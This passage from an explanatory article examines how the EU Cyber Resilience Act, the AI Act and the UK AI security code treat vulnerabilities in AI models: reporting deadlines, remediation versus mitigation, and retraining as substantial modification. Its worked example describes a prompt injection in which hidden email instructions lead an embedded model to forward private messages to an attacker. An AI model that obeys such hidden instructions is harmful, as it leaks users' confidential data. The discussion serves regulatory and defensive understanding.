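Cloud services outside the Act may still have security duties under another EU law, NIS2. The Act also excludes some products that have their own rules, including medical devices and most road vehicles, so it would not cover the Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on the road.

Open-source software comes under the Act if its developer supplies it commercially, for example by using it to sell other services. A site that only hosts other people's software is not supplying it commercially. Organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties. From December 2027 they must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop. Authorities can't fine them under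 the Act.

An open-weight model may not qualify as open-source software under the Act. The Act's definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software. Some model licences restrict use, and it is unclear what counts as the source code of a set of weights.

A company that builds someone else's model into its product is responsible for flaws in the whole product. It must check the model before using it, report any vulnerability it finds to whoever maintains the model, and deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If it writes a software change to address the vulnerability, it must share that change with the maintainer too. Owners of the product then have someone to turn to, even if the model's original developer has no duties under the Act.

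### The link to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. This wording leaves more room for alleviation than "remediate" does in the Cyber Resilience Act.

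If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, its manufacturer can meet the security requirements of both that law and the AI Act together. To do so, it must satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act and show in its declaration of conformity that the product has the protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the recitals, which explain a law's purpose, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

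This arrangement does not cover accuracy or robustness. A camera that fails to detect someone in a patterned T-shirt could meet the cybersecurity requirements and still have a robustness problem under the AI Act.

A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin between those dates, on 11 December 2027.

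### Reports within 24 hours

Manufacturers must report a vulnerability if they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

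Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into their updates. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to these incidents too, but the final report is due within a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting duties cover products already on the market. CISA, by contrast, gave the agencies using Langflow three days to fix the flaw.

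According to Jones Day (2026), the European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but authorities are likely to follow it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that under this guidance, a manufacturer is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a vulnerability has been exploited. The manufacturer can investigate before the reporting period starts, but must do so as soon as possible.

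Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer chooses a national response team, usually in the country where it makes most of its product-security decisions. That team forwards the report to teams in other countries where the product is available. The platform opened without an automated way to file, so someone has to enter each report in a web form.

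The national team can delay forwarding a report in exceptional cases, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way. If no fix or mitigation exists, strict security rules limit the details to people who need them. This is a sensible precaution for AI flaws that may never be fixed.

The Act does not require reports of vulnerabilities found through good-faith research. Even if it had applied to EchoLeak, no report would have been required, because Aim's researchers found the flaw and Microsoft said it had not affected any customers.

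### A prompt injection with no complete fix

Suppose a German company starts selling an email program in January 2028. The program contains an open-weight model that runs on the customer's computer, summarises messages and can forward them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the model forwards private messages to the attacker. At 10:00 on Monday 6 March, the company becomes reasonably certain that this has happened. On 20 March it releases a filter that blocks most but not all versions of the attack.

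| Deadline | What the company must send |
|---|---|
| 10:00 on Tuesday 7 March | An early warning that names the EU countries where it knows the program is available |
| 10:00 on Thursday 9 March | General information about the program, the flaw and the attack, with any steps the company has taken or users can take |
| 3 April | A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the update and, if known, the attacker |

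The company must also tell affected customers, and all customers if appropriate. If it takes too long, the national team can tell them.

The 14-day deadline for the final report starts once the filter is available, even though the filter is only a mitigation. If the company had nothing to offer, the deadline would not start, though the national team could still ask for a progress report. If an attacker gets past the filter in May with new wording, the company might treat this as another exploit of the vulnerability it has already reported, or as a new vulnerability in the filter. The Act does not explain how to count such cases.

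It is also uncertain whether the filter satisfies the duty to "address and remediate" the vulnerability, because the Act does not define remediation. If remediation means removing the cause, as it usually does, the company would be in breach for as long as the model could follow hidden instructions. But another duty in the same annex requires updates so that vulnerabilities are "fixed or mitigated", and the remediation duty depends on the risks the product poses. The more lenient reading, that mitigation is enough, seems more likely to prevail, because the strict one would come close to banning any product whose language model reads untrusted text.

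Even under the lenient reading, the company should probably do more than add a filter. It could remove the model's ability to forward messages, or require the customer to approve each one. Both changes would be in ordinary code, so the company could test them more reliably than the filter.

The requirement that products go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" may cause more trouble. It applies where relevant, based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The company could not plausibly claim in 2028 that it didn't know about prompt injection. It could argue that the requirement is incompatible with the nature of the product, which the recitals allow if the manufacturer explains why in its technical documents. It would then have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. It would probably still have to meet all the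 duties for handling vulnerabilities, because the recitals expect manufacturers to do so.

A company that knows its product doesn't comply must correct it, or withdraw or recall it if appropriate. Withdrawal or recall would be a drastic response to a flaw that most language models share, but it might be reasonable if the product handled very sensitive messages and no safeguard reduced the risk enough.

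### When retraining changes the product

The company might instead retrain the model. The Act treats some later changes as a "substantial modification", which can require a new conformity assessment to check that the product meets the Act's requirements. A security update does not normally count as one if it reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged, even if it affects performance. According to the recitals, such updates usually make only minor changes to source code. Retraining can change much more, so the company would need to show that the retraining had not increased risk elsewhere.

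The distinction matters even more for older products. Apart from its reporting duties, the Act applies to products already on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A manufacturer might therefore hesitate to replace a product's old model if doing so would bring the product under the full Act. Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the Commission's guidance, a substantial modification does not automatically extend the support period, but the manufacturer must reconsider the period's length.

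From December 2027, anyone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially will take on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed. This could include a company that fine-tunes a model inside an existing product and sells the result. The rule would do little about the many fine-tuned copies that people share without making money from them.

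### The UK's voluntary code

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, then published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. Both deal more directly with models than the Cyber Resilience Act does.

Under the Code, developers should provide security updates where possible and have contingency plans to mitigate the risk where they can't. This avoids the difficulty over "remediate", because it allows for systems that will have no update. Under the Code, developers should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. The EU law requires regular tests but doesn't specifically require one after retraining. A developer who followed the Code would be more likely to notice regression, or an old flaw that had returned.

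The Code is voluntary, however, and "where possible" gives developers a lot of discretion. Following the ETSI specification also does not automatically show compliance with the Act. For that, the EU would have to recognise a version of the specification as a harmonised standard.

### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They can't yet use it to make a company remediate a flaw in a model, because that duty only starts in December 2027. The AI Act's security requirement for high-risk systems is not yet in force either, and the UK Code is voluntary.

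The reporting duty already applies, but the fines for breaching it may not apply yet. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provision that brought reporting forward to September 2026 does not mention the article on fines, so on a literal reading, authorities can't impose them until December 2027, even if a company fails to report.

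The public may also never learn of an exploited flaw in a model that a manufacturer reports, because the reporting platform is designed to keep notifications confidential. Once a fix or mitigation is available, ENISA can add a publicly known vulnerability to the EU's database with the manufacturer's agreement. By 11 September 2028, the Commission must report on how well the platform works.
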